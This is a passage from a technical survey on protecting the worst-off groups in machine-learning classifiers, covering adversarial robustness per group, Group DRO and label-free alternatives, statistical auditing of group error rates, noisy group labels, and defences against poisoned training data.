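The situation is worse if the classifier has to infer membership from the altered input. Suppose the file in the two-threshold example doesn't record the groups but contains a second feature v, spread evenly from 0 to 1 and independent of x. Group B is everyone with v above 0.9. The attacker can shift x by 0.02, as before, and can also shift v. The table shows the robust loss of the list "if v is above 0.9, use threshold 0.6, otherwise use 0.4".

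| Largest shift in v | Robust loss in A | Robust loss in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 4.4% | 8% |
| 0.04 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 0.10 | 6.2% | 24% |

A single threshold of 0.5 gives both groups 12%, regardless of v. The list is therefore better for B only while the attacker's shift is smaller than 0.04. The minority is harmed more because a strip of given width along the boundary contains a larger share of a small group. With a shift of 0.02, the attacker can make 20% of B look like members of A, but only 2.2% of A look like members of B.

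More generally, a list that reads membership from the altered input has a robust loss in each group of at most

(robust loss with true membership) + (share of the group whose membership the attacker can disguise)

The builder can estimate the second term before relying on such a test. When the perturbation set is small enough to list, as with 666 pairs of masks, this only requires running the membership test on every alteration of each example and counting the examples whose result ever changes.

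For some groups, the membership test is as vulnerable as the classifier it is supposed to help. If the groups are stop signs and hydrants, a patch that makes a stop sign look like a hydrant makes both fail.

### Whether stronger robust bounds are possible without membership

Ahmadi and colleagues left open whether better bounds on each group's robust loss are possible, and no later work appears to have answered this. The 2026 papers on multi-group learning do not consider an attacker. *Multigroup Robustness* (2024) considers one that corrupts the training data but does not change the inputs to the trained classifier.

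The most ambitious improvement would be to replace the shared benchmark with the per-group benchmark, but a small example shows that this is not always possible. Suppose one group consists of pictures of distant stop signs and the other of distant hydrants. In every picture, one pair of masks hides the object completely and leaves the same empty street. Always answering "stop sign" gives zero robust loss in the first group, and always answering "hydrant" gives zero in the second, so both per-group benchmarks are zero.

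But a classifier has to give the empty street one label, so its robust loss is 100% in one of the groups. Choosing the label at random still leaves an expected loss of at least 50% in one group. Allowing a constant multiple of the per-group benchmark doesn't help, because the benchmark is zero. Reading membership from the masked picture doesn't help either, since the picture no longer shows which group it came from. In Rothblum and Yona's terms, robust loss is not compatible, because the best answer to an altered input depends on which original it came from.

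The per-group benchmark might still be achievable when no alteration makes members of different groups look the same. A classifier that infers membership from the altered input can then succeed, but a vote of rules from the hypothesis class sometimes can't. If the class contains only "always yes" and "always no", every vote gives everyone the same answer, even when one group should always get a "yes" and the other a "no". A method that overcame this would have to build more complicated predictors, which might in effect be membership tests.

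A more modest improvement would keep the shared benchmark and remove the factor of two. Larsen and colleagues' hardness result for fixed classifiers does not seem to prevent this, because it requires conflicting labels at the same x, which the model of Ahmadi and colleagues excludes.

But an attacker can bring such conflicts back. This can happen when each group has its own unaltered pictures, with no conflicting labels, but the attacker can turn each of them into one of a set of pictures that the groups share. If the rules in the class label all the unaltered pictures correctly, each group's robust loss depends only on the answers to the shared pictures, where the labels conflict just as in the original hard cases. A fast algorithm that reached OPT + ε for robust loss would therefore solve those cases too. The argument needs only two versions of each picture.

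The hardness result applies only when ε is very small. It leaves open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee, for example, 1.1 × OPT for every group.

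## Training neural networks for the worst-off group, with and without group labels

Neural-network training can't meet the assumptions behind the proven bounds, so practitioners usually still give more weight to groups on which the model performs poorly, but without most of the guarantees. Their methods vary widely in how much they depend on group labels, and some that seem to need none still use them to choose the final model.

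### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The standard method since 2020 has been group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the same work that reported the gaps in Waterbirds and CelebA. It looks for the network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average training loss in group g. The method keeps an importance q_g for each group and repeats three steps on small batches of examples:

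1. Compute the current loss L_g of each group.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), then rescale so that they add up to 1.
3. Change θ slightly in the direction that reduces the sum of q_g × L_g.

With the usual step size η of 0.01, if one group's loss is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its importance to the other's grows by about 1% at each step. If the difference persists, the ratio grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps and about 150 in 500.

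Boosting methods with guarantees train a new classifier before each time they change the weights, and keep all the classifiers for a vote. Group DRO trains a single network throughout, so it takes far less compute, but its convergence proof requires a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex.

Step 1 requires the group of every training example, which in CelebA means 162,770 labels. The finished network reads only the picture.

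In CelebA, as in Waterbirds, each group combines an attribute with the correct label, so no classifier could receive the group at prediction time. Defining groups this way also makes the test stricter, because a low rate of one kind of error can't offset a high rate of the other. Among men, for example, missed blonds count only toward the error for blond men, and false alarms only toward the error for dark-haired men.

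Like the outer loop of Ahmadi and colleagues, Group DRO has nothing to correct if the network fits every training picture, so Sagawa and colleagues combined it with a strong penalty on large network weights. Jeong, Kahng and Kim repeated the experiment with this penalty on both ERM and Group DRO in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (NeurIPS 2025). ERM was right on only 23.5% of the worst group in Waterbirds and 39.2% in CelebA, while Group DRO reached 84.1% and 85.7%. Average accuracy in CelebA fell from 95.9% with ERM to 93.7% with Group DRO. In these experiments, the penalty did little for the worst group unless training also shifted weight between groups.

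### A separate output layer for each group

A single network may serve groups badly if they need different rules. Jeong and colleagues give the network one shared body, which turns an input into features, and a separate output layer, or head, for each group. If L(i, j) is the loss of head i on examples from group j, they minimise

sum over i of L(i, i) + γ × maximum over i and j of L(i, j)

The first term keeps each head accurate on its own group. The second targets the worst pairing of a head and a group (with four groups, there are 16 pairings). The constant γ sets the balance between the two terms.

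At prediction time the group is unknown, so the classifier averages the outputs of all the heads. When the heads are linear, this average equals the output of one head with averaged weights. The finished classifier is then no more flexible than an ordinary Group DRO network, so any improvement must come from training.

The alternative is a gate, a small extra network that uses the features to set how much each head counts. This gate doesn't receive group membership as an input, but it may infer it from the features, which brings the usual problems of proxies. A gate that does receive group membership makes the classifier group-aware. The neural version of the model in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a gate that takes sensitive attributes such as sex and race as input. The separate predictors don't use these attributes,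 but changing someone's recorded race can still change the final prediction by changing how much each predictor counts.

Jeong and colleagues compared their method with 19 others on eight datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for four of the datasets and the average over all eight. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, with six groups defined by race and gender.

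| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Reweighting by group size | 86.9 | 89.7 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 68.7 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 67.4 |
| Separate heads, averaged | 83.8 | 90.4 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Separate heads, with a gate | 84.1 | 91.1 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 70.0 |

Using group labels matters much more than the choice of method. On CheXpert, the most direct test of protected attributes here, every method in the table that uses group labels gains about 25 percentage points over ERM. Simple reweighting, which gives small groups a larger, fixed weight, does slightly better on CheXpert than the new method, and its average is only 1.3 points below the best.

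Extra heads alone explain little of the improvement over Group DRO. When Jeong and colleagues gave Group DRO several heads, its average rose by only 0.4 points. They also chose each method's settings using group labels, following the benchmark's most generous protocol, which they say is not feasible in deployment. The absolute accuracies are therefore probably optimistic.

### Why no method can protect arbitrary groups

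Many developers have no group labels. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* that the general problem then has no solution, because any classifier that makes a mistake has a worst-group accuracy of zero under some division of people into groups.

If any set of people can count as a group, every model that makes a mistake has a worst-group error of 100%, because the people it misjudges form a group. A lender's model that misjudges 10 of 1,000 applicants is wrong about everyone in the group made up of those 10, and a model that misjudges only one applicant is wrong about everyone in a group of one. Any method that works without group labels therefore has to assume something about the groups that matter, usually that they are large or that their members have something recognisable in common.

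### Guarding every sufficiently large group

In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method that aims to protect every group that makes up at least a share ρ of the population, whoever belongs to it. The method trains only on examples whose loss is above a threshold.

Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, noted that ignoring easy examples can harm the people they represent for no benefit. In their version, an adversary gives each example a weight between a small positive number and 1, with an average of ρ. The adversary raises the weights of examples with high losses, the network trains with the new weights, and these two steps repeat. Because no weight reaches zero, reducing losses outside the worst group still improves the training objective.

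A classifier's worst-off group of share ρ consists of the people with the highest losses. If the loss counts mistakes and the overall error e is less than ρ, this group contains every mistake and its error is e / ρ. The only way to lower that error is to lower e, which ERM already aims to do. For a classifier that gives each person a definite answer, minimising the worst error among groups of this size is therefore the same as minimising the average error. The methods of Hashimoto and Martinez differ from ERM because they train on losses that also depend on the classifier's confidence, such as cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers.

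Martinez and colleagues proved that this approach breaks down when ρ is too small. For cross-entropy and a similar loss called the Brier score, the critical size is

number of labels × average probability of the least likely label

When the worst-off group can be small enough, the best protection is to give every label the same probability for everyone, which is useless as a classifier. With two labels, this happens when the group's share of the population is at most twice the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve. For example, if the lowest possible error rate is 15%, a group that makes up 30% of the population can contain all the mistakes. Half its members then get the wrong answer, the same error rate as a coin flip.

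The Adult dataset of US census records is close to this example. Hou and Zhang's classifiers had an error of about 15% when predicting high incomes from it, and Martinez and colleagues observed the breakdown at a group size of about 30%. Black people make up 9.6% of the dataset and Asian and Pacific Islander people 2.9%. A classifier that protected every group this small would have to guess at random. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Martinez and colleagues' method for three values of ρ.

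| Smallest protected group | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the population | 62.3 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| 25% | 65.0 | 69.7 | 64.1 |
| 40% | 80.2 | 88.0 | 79.1 |

Protecting smaller groups made the classifier worse for all three. Even at 40%, its accuracy was some percentage points below the roughly 85% that other classifiers reach on these data.

The method also singled out people whom a builder concerned about race would not expect. With ρ at 15%, white people with high incomes made up 45.3% of the high-risk group but only 21.4% of the dataset, while Black people made up 5.6% of the group and 9.6% of the dataset. High incomes are rarer and harder to predict in these data, so training on hard cases mostly meant training on high earners.

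### SPECTRE and small racial groups

*Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods guard against populations that are too extreme and dominated by outliers. Its method, SPECTRE, considers a narrower set of populations. It first computes several hundred values for each person, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the person's features. It then keeps only populations in which the average of each value is close to its average in the training data, and finds the rule with the lowest worst-case error across them. The restriction usually excludes populations made up of a few outliers, because their averages differ too much from those in the training data.

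SPECTRE isn't a neural network, but it competes with several. It uses no group labels in training, and Barrainkua and colleagues also tuned it without them. They tested it on 40 tasks from the American Community Survey, predicting either employment or income in each of 20 states. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for predicting employment in three states, with groups defined by race. The plain ERM baselines are logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The SPECTRE results are for the version tuned for overall accuracy.

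| Method | Connecticut | Louisiana | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41.2 | 41.9 | 61.0 |
| XGBoost | 58.0 | 46.6 | 65.6 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 13.4 | 25.1 | 38.5 |
| Martinez and colleagues | 39.9 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 54.1 | 21.0 | 49.1 |
| SPECTRE | 62.7 | 66.1 | 64.5 |

SPECTRE's overall accuracy was 1.5 to 1.8 points below XGBoost's in these states, a small loss if the gains for the worst group are real. The evidence for those gains is weak, though, because the smallest racial group had only 8 people in Connecticut and one in Louisiana. Whenever that one person was in the test set, a single wrong prediction reduced the worst-group accuracy to zero. In Michigan, where the smallest group had 21 people, SPECTRE did no better than XGBoost.

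The older label-free methods did badly in all three states. Hashimoto's method had an overall accuracy of 50.0% to 52.3%, about the same as chance. The critical size predicts this failure. XGBoost was wrong about 21% of the time in Connecticut, so any guarantee for groups smaller than about 40% of the population may have been impossible there.

SPECTRE did not help on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in Florida. Logistic regression was 59.5% accurate on the worst-off racial group, compared with 56.6% for Group DRO and 53.9% to 59.0% for SPECTRE, depending on how it was tuned. Barrainkua and colleagues found the likely reason when they trained a separate model on each racial group and most of these models also performed poorly. When even the best classifier for one group alone makes many mistakes, giving that group more weight can't help much, and the builder needs better features or more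 data.

### Finding groups from errors and features

Other methods assume that the neglected examples share something a network can detect. Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains a network by ERM, collects the examples with high losses, and trains again with more copies of them. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background tends to misclassify birds in unusual places, so its errors help identify examples from the small groups.

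Jain and colleagues remove the training examples that most harm predictions for the groups on which the model does poorly. To find them, they estimate how much each training example helps or harms the prediction for each validation example. Without group labels, they score validation examples by the main way these estimates vary between them. Within each class, they treat the 35% of validation examples at one end of this scale as the neglected group.

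On Waterbirds, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% with ERM to 81.0% without any group labels, and to 87.2% with group labels for the validation set only. For hair colour in CelebA, the three figures were 45.9%, 83.8% and 90.0%. For classifying people in CelebA portraits as old or young, with groups defined by age and gender, the label-free version reached 76.0%, compared with 56.7% for ERM, and did as well as the version with labels. The main drawback is the computation needed to estimate the effects, which typically involves training 100 models.

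Many methods that claim to do without group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, cite evidence that the worst-group accuracy of many such methods drops severely when these labels are missing. They also found that most methods did no better than ERM when the training data lacked some combinations of features, for example when it included red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes.

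The alternative from Tsirigotis and colleagues first trains a network without any labels, then adds a simple classifier that tends to pick up the shortcut. Suppose this biased classifier answers "waterbird" for a set of pictures, and 95% of them do show waterbirds. While training the final network on those pictures, they add log 0.95 to its score for "waterbird" and log 0.05 to its score for "landbird". These additions already account for the shortcut, so the network has to learn whatever else distinguishes the birds. They leave the additions out at prediction time. They also use the biased classifier's answers in place of group labels to choose the settings, and report results that match or beat those of methods that choose settings with real group labels.

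### How much the remaining labels contribute

ProME, from August 2026, uses group labels for the validation set but not for the much larger training set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, build it in four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for a few passes through the data.
2. Average the network's features within each class to get a typical example, and score each training example by how much closer it lies to its own class than to the other one.
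3. Split the training examples at the median score and continue training, with a penalty if the losses in the two halves differ.
4. Freeze several saved versions of the network, refit the last layer of each on validation examples with equal weight for each group, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

The split in step 3 can only be rough. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the unusual background, so these pictures can make up at most 10% of the low-scoring half.

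The table gives the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues report. XRM, one of the methods they compare, trains two networks on random halves of the data and uses their confident mistakes to infer groups for Group DRO.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM, then Group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
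| Just Train Twice | Choosing the model | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| ERM with a refitted last layer | Refitting and choosing | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | Refitting and choosing | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

Without group labels, XRM comes close to Group DRO on Waterbirds and slightly beats it on the other two datasets. Developers who can't collect group labels still have a good chance of improving on ERM when the neglected groups are as distinctive as those in these datasets.

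The comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues took every row except ProME's from earlier publications, which used different procedures. Such differences matter even for the ERM baseline, whose published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds include 23.5%, 57.9%, 60.0%, 69.1% and 74.9%. A method that beats one of these figures by 15 points could still fall below another, so comparisons are much more informative when all methods are run under the same conditions.

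Wang and colleagues ran some of these, and the results suggest that most of the gain in worst-group accuracy comes from refitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, four variants of the earlier training steps had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before refitting and between 90.3% and 91.6% after it. The variant without the penalty from step 3 did as well as the one with it. Refitting an ordinary ERM network gives 92.9%, only 0.2 points less than ProME. On CivilComments, ProME leads by 8.6 points, but the variants there were also within 0.34 points of each other after refitting, so it is unclear where the lead comes from.

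The choice of examples for refitting can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. When Wang and colleagues refitted ProME's last layer on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with group-labelled training pictures and 92.5% with validation pictures. The smallest training group in Waterbirds has only 56 pictures. In CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387, the difference was less than 2 points.

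The description "no training labels" can mislead a builder with legal constraints. Refitting assigns people weights by group while fitting the layer that produces the answer, so it raises the same legal doubts as any other training on group labels, even if only the validation set has them. Just Train Twice uses group labels only to choose between trained models, which is closer to what Nassau County did with its police exam. XRM uses group labels for neither step, although someone still needs them to check the result.

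### Gaps between groups under attack

All these accuracies are for unaltered inputs. To defend a network against attacks, builders normally use adversarial training, which replaces each training example with the altered version that currently gives the highest loss. Combining this with Group DRO gives the objective

minimise over θ: maximum over g of (average over examples in g of (maximum over x′ in U(x) of the loss on x′))

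This is the neural counterpart of worst-group robust loss. For most perturbation sets, training can only approximate the inner maximum, so a network may not be robust even if its training loss is low.

Ordinary adversarial training can create large gaps in accuracy between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. For automobiles, the network was right on 93% of unaltered pictures and 67% of attacked ones. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. Networks trained only on unaltered pictures did not show such a disparity, and class size can't explain it because all ten classes have the same number of pictures. Cats resemble several other classes, so small alterations are probably enough to erase the difference.

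Xu and colleagues responded by giving more weight to the classes with the highest errors, and in one version by training those classes against larger alterations. How such changes affect the average depends heavily on group size. With ten equal classes, a 10-point gain in one class's robust accuracy offsets a loss of about 1.1 points in each of the other nine. The average worsens much more when the worst group is small, as in the two-threshold example under attack, where protecting the smaller group more than doubled the average robust loss.

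The 50-point gap between automobiles and cats is weak evidence about race or sex. The robustness bias that Nanda and colleagues found in face datasets is more relevant. Reweighting may also fail for the same reason as on COMPAS, if the network can't learn a robust rule even for the worst group alone. A builder can test this with little effort by adversarially training a network on only that group's examples and then attacking it.

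## Checking the finished classifier group by group

A check needs examples that the builder did not use for training or for choosing between versions. A check on the training pictures would have missed the Waterbirds network's problem. The builder should also list the groups before seeing any results, because anyone who tries enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad.

### Choosing the groups and labelling people

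The list should cover the protected attributes that matter for the decision and their intersections, such as Black women in the police face-search test. It should also cover conditions that could confuse the classifier, such as the type of camera.

Checking a classifier only on groups defined by recorded attributes can miss its worst failures. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. When they grouped the images by recorded facts such as sex, age, race and other diagnoses, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. They then grouped the images with a clustering algorithm, using the network's predictions and features from a separate image-and-language model. Accuracy in the resulting 15 groups ranged from 61% to 92%.

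In the worst of these groups, the network classified almost every heart as enlarged and correctly identified only 2% of the healthy ones. This is partly because clustering by predictions tends to put the network's positive predictions together. Such a group is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the network performs poorly on some kind of patient. Another group, with 76% accuracy, contained many patients with pacemakers, and a check by race or sex would not have revealed it.

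The groups that reveal a gap can be the wrong ones to use for repairing it. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built four datasets in which a shortcut indicated the right answer for 87.5% of training examples but only half of the test examples. In the chest X-ray dataset, the shortcut was the presence of a pacemaker, which indicated the right answer for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. A network that relied on it could therefore look biased by sex.

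Reweighting the sexes, the natural response to that gap, leaves the pacemaker shortcut working for 80% to 95% of the weighted examples, whatever the weights. Weighting by combinations of pacemaker and correct label can reduce this to 50%. Averaged over two reweighting methods, accuracy in the worse-off group was 70.5% with ERM, 69.4% after reweighting by the groups that showed the gap, and 77.9% after reweighting by shortcut and label. In 10 of 16 experiments, using the groups that showed the gap made overall performance worse than doing nothing.

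Alloula and colleagues studied only shortcuts they had planted themselves, but in practice a builder may not know what the shortcut is. They found that splitting groups more finely made no significant difference to training, so a builder who is unsure which attribute matters loses little by training with groups based on combinations of attributes. When checking the finished classifier, however, finer groups give less reliable results because each contains fewer people.

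The most reliable group labels come from asking people, as the National Physical Laboratory did. The builder can recruit extra people from small groups, since this doesn't distort any group's error rate. People who decline to state their ethnicity may differ from those who agree, but the builder can compare the classifier's error on the two sets without knowing anyone's group. The law may limit how long the builder keeps the labels.

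### Measuring error and robust loss

The first measurement is each group's error on unaltered inputs. If missed cases do more harm than false alarms, or the reverse, the builder should count the two separately. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan argue in *KAISEN* (2026) that missed cases matter most for a hospital's sepsis alarm, because each hour without treatment raises the risk of death.

Robust loss is harder to measure because the builder usually can't try every allowed alteration. An attack that succeeds proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that example, but an attack that fails proves nothing about other attacks. As *RobustBlack* (2024) explains, the accuracy that remains after an attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose limit. Certificates cover every allowed alteration, so they supply the opposite limit:

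error under attack ≤ robust loss ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

These limits can be very far apart. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for PatchCleanser on photographs of traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The table shows these figures converted into limits on robust loss.

| Network | Training | Robust loss at least | Robust loss at most |
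|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN | Ordinary | 27.2% | 98.3% |
| Wide CNN | With masks | 19.1% | 46.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 14.3% | 40.0% |

The patches in this test targeted the undefended network, so an adaptive attack, designed against PatchCleanser itself, might have done more damage. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers used adaptive attacks to break seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018, and later all thirteen in a selection published between 2018 and 2020. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also found that adaptive attacks got past many patch defences, although one called PAD resisted them fairly well.

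Using attacks to compare groups can also identify the wrong group as less robust. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) compares two attacks with a direct calculation on 151 ways of dividing the data. Each attack's result differed from the direct calculation about which side was less robust in 26 of the 151 cases. Certificates don't always show which group is less robust either. If one group's robust loss lies between 14% and 40% and another's between 19% and 47%, either group could be the easier one to attack.

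When the perturbation set is small enough to list, the builder can test every perturbation on every picture. With 200 pictures per group and 666 pairs of masks, this takes 133,200 classifications per group. This gives the exact robust loss against masks on those pictures, which is also an upper bound on PatchCleanser's robust loss against patches.

### How far to trust a group's figure

A group's measured error varies by chance from one test sample to another. If the true error is p and the sample has n people, the typical size of this variation is

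standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a group of 200 people with a true error rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is 2.1 percentage points, so a measured rate of 8% or 12% would not be unusual.

Picking out the worst of several groups adds a bias. If ten groups of 200 people all have a true error of 10%, the highest measured error will average about 13% and the lowest about 7%. A builder who reported the difference would find a gap of more than 6 points where none exists. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that all the common summaries of group differences have this upward bias. Their remedy uses the variance between groups:

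corrected variance = observed variance − average of the squared standard errors

Suppose the ten groups have measured errors of 7, 8, 8.5, 9, 10, 10, 10.5, 11, 12 and 14%. The highest error is twice the lowest, but chance alone could explain all these differences. The observed variance is 4.2 squared percentage points, which is less than the average squared standard error of 4.5, so the corrected variance is negative and counts as zero.

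Builders often estimate a margin of error for such a figure by bootstrapping, which means redrawing random samples from the test data and repeating the calculation. Each redraw adds more chance variation, so the builder has to subtract about twice as much of it. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance. The 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero with the single correction, but contained it 99.7% of the time with the double correction. On the Adult census data, the rate of correctly identified high earners appeared to vary by race and age under uncorrected intervals, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

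The corrected variance doesn't estimate the worst group's error. To estimate it, the builder can use half of the test data to pick the worst group and the other half to measure that group's error. This removes the bias from picking and measuring on the same data, but leaves fewer people for each step. Alternatively, the builder can use all the data for both steps and widen the intervals to account for checking ten groups. The group with 28 mistakes among 200 people then has an error rate interval from 8.5% to 22.3%.

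Detecting a five-point difference takes more people than many test sets contain. To have an 80% chance of telling a true error rate of 15% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the builder needs 686 people in each group. If this is one of ten comparisons, the number rises to about 1,160. With only 200 people in each group, the test would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the builder needs a random sample of about 13,700 people to get 686 from that group.

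Estimating the missed-case rate requires a still larger sample because, as Roy and colleagues point out, only people who have the condition count toward it. If 20% of a group of 200 have the condition, the estimate uses only 40 people, and its standard error is 4.7 percentage points when the true rate is 10%.

Other measures have similar problems. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that only 57 of 156 clinical subgroups gave enough statistical power to compare two models' performance. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) tested for differences between groups in how well a model ranks people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 500 people per group, the difference had to be at least 0.1 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

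For very small groups, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual formula with a Bayesian calculation when any relevant count is below 30. Its main test compares selection rates, but the same approach can be used for error rates. If all error rates are assumed equally likely beforehand and the classifier makes no mistakes on a group of 20 people, the 95% interval for that group's error rate is about 0.1% to 16%.

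A rule that passes any classifier without a statistically significant gap between groups rewards builders for testing few people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures that encourage builders to gather more data instead. One simple rule that does this requires the upper end of the 95% interval for each group's error rate to be below a limit. With a limit of 15%, a group with 10 mistakes among 100 people fails because its interval reaches 17.4%, while a group with 20 mistakes among 200 people just passes at 14.9%.

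### Testing what the classifier knows about the group

A classifier may still have information about an attribute that the builder left out. To test this, the builder trains a second model, called a probe, to predict the attribute, first from the inputs x and then from the classifier's internal features, such as the values that feed a neural network's last layer. The probe's test set should contain equally many people from each group. Otherwise, if group A is 90% of the population, a probe that always predicts "A" is 90% accurate.

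If the probe scores high on the inputs, they contain proxies for group membership, as in the loan data from which a model inferred gender with up to 91% accuracy. A high score on the internal features means the classifier carries that information too. Neither result shows that the classifier uses it to treat the groups differently. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other repay their loans. Someone could then guess a person's group with 65% accuracy from a perfect classifier's answers, because the groups repay at different rates. The builder can remove this effect by running the probe separately on people who repaid and people who didn't.

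A probe may score low only because it is too weak. If every probe stays near 50% on the inputs, the classifier probably cannot infer group membership from them, and this may reduce its accuracy, as in the two-threshold example. If a probe scores close to 100% on the inputs, the classifier may be able to infer group membership without being given it.

To look for different treatment, the builder can compare people with the same expected outcome. One way, suggested by the formula that Generali Lince and colleagues build on, is to estimate from x each person's expected outcome and probability of belonging to the group. If that probability still helps to predict the classifier's answer once the expected outcome is known, people who look like members of the group are getting different answers from others with the same expected outcome. This could also happen because a crude model happens to fit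 one group badly, so the builder needs to look more closely at the features involved.

Roy and colleagues tested a more direct method, which moves suspected proxies toward a reference group's average and records how the predictions change. On synthetic data with known causes, the method gave the right diagnosis in all 144 controlled cases. With the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the disparity, and its output showed no sign of the failure.

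### When group labels are missing or wrong

Random mistakes in group labels usually make the gap in error rates between groups look smaller. Suppose the true error rate is 20% in group B and 5% in everyone else. If a fifth of the people labelled B belong to other groups, the measured error rate in B is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the labelled group is the same size as the true group, the classifier's error rates on the two groups differ by at most the share of true members who have the wrong label. If that share is 8% and the measured error rate is 10%, the true error rate is at most 18%. To estimate the share, the builder needs a smaller dataset with both the recorded and the true group labels, but it doesn't have to include the classifier's inputs or the correct answers.

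When there are no group labels, auditors often estimate each person's probability of belonging to a group, for example from a surname, and count the person toward each group in proportion. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the resulting bias for measures such as false positive and false negative rates, and gives a range of plausible values that an auditor can report. The bias can be large even if the probabilities are right on average. Suppose 200 people each have a 50% chance of belonging to group B, and 100 of them do. The classifier makes 20 mistakes on the members of B and 5 on the others. Because everyone counts half toward each group, both groups appear to have an error rate of 12.5%, when the real rates are 20% and 5%.

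Training can also allow for wrong group labels. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested two methods that enforce a fairness limit on every group that the labels could plausibly describe. One uses only the share of wrong labels, and the other uses the probability of each kind of labelling mistake. On the Adult data, they randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the race labels and required each group's true positive rate to stay close to the overall rate. Both methods met this requirement on average at every noise level, while training that made no allowance for wrong labels violated it more as the noise increased. Both methods also had a higher overall error, especially the first.

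Ordinary reweighting may be good enough when few labels are wrong. Alloula and colleagues found that Group DRO and resampling lost performance once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but still did better than ERM.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't alter inputs after deployment may still be able to corrupt the training data (data poisoning). Corrupting one group's records can harm predictions for another group. *Multigroup Robustness* illustrates this with a learner that can choose only "always yes" or "always no". If 5,010 of 10,000 training labels are "no", the attacker can reverse every prediction by changing 11 of those to "yes", even if all 11 belong to one group.

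The effect also appears in ordinary models. In experiments on US census data, changing the income labels of white men biased the predictions for white women and for Black men and women, whose own records were unchanged. Reweighting could reduce the number of false records needed to attack a minority directly. If a minority of 5% gets the same total weight as everyone else, each of its records, true or false, counts 19 times as much as a record from the majority.

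The 2024 defence aims to ensure that corruption in one group's data does little harm to the others. It starts with any trained model that outputs probabilities and repeats these steps:

1. For each listed group, add up the differences between predictions and labels in the training data, and divide by the size of the whole dataset.
2. If the result is further from zero than a tolerance ε for some group, shift all predictions in that group by ε in the direction that reduces the difference.
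3. Stop when every group is within the tolerance.

Each shift lowers the average squared error by at least ε², so the procedure ends after at most 1/ε² shifts. A group's average prediction can then change only by about as much as the attacker changed that group's own data. In the census experiments, the adjusted models kept their accuracy and resisted the attacks.

The protection is weak for small groups because the tolerance applies to the whole dataset. With ε = 0.01, the average prediction for a group with a 5% share can still be off by 20 percentage points. The defence also doesn't protect a group whose own records are false.

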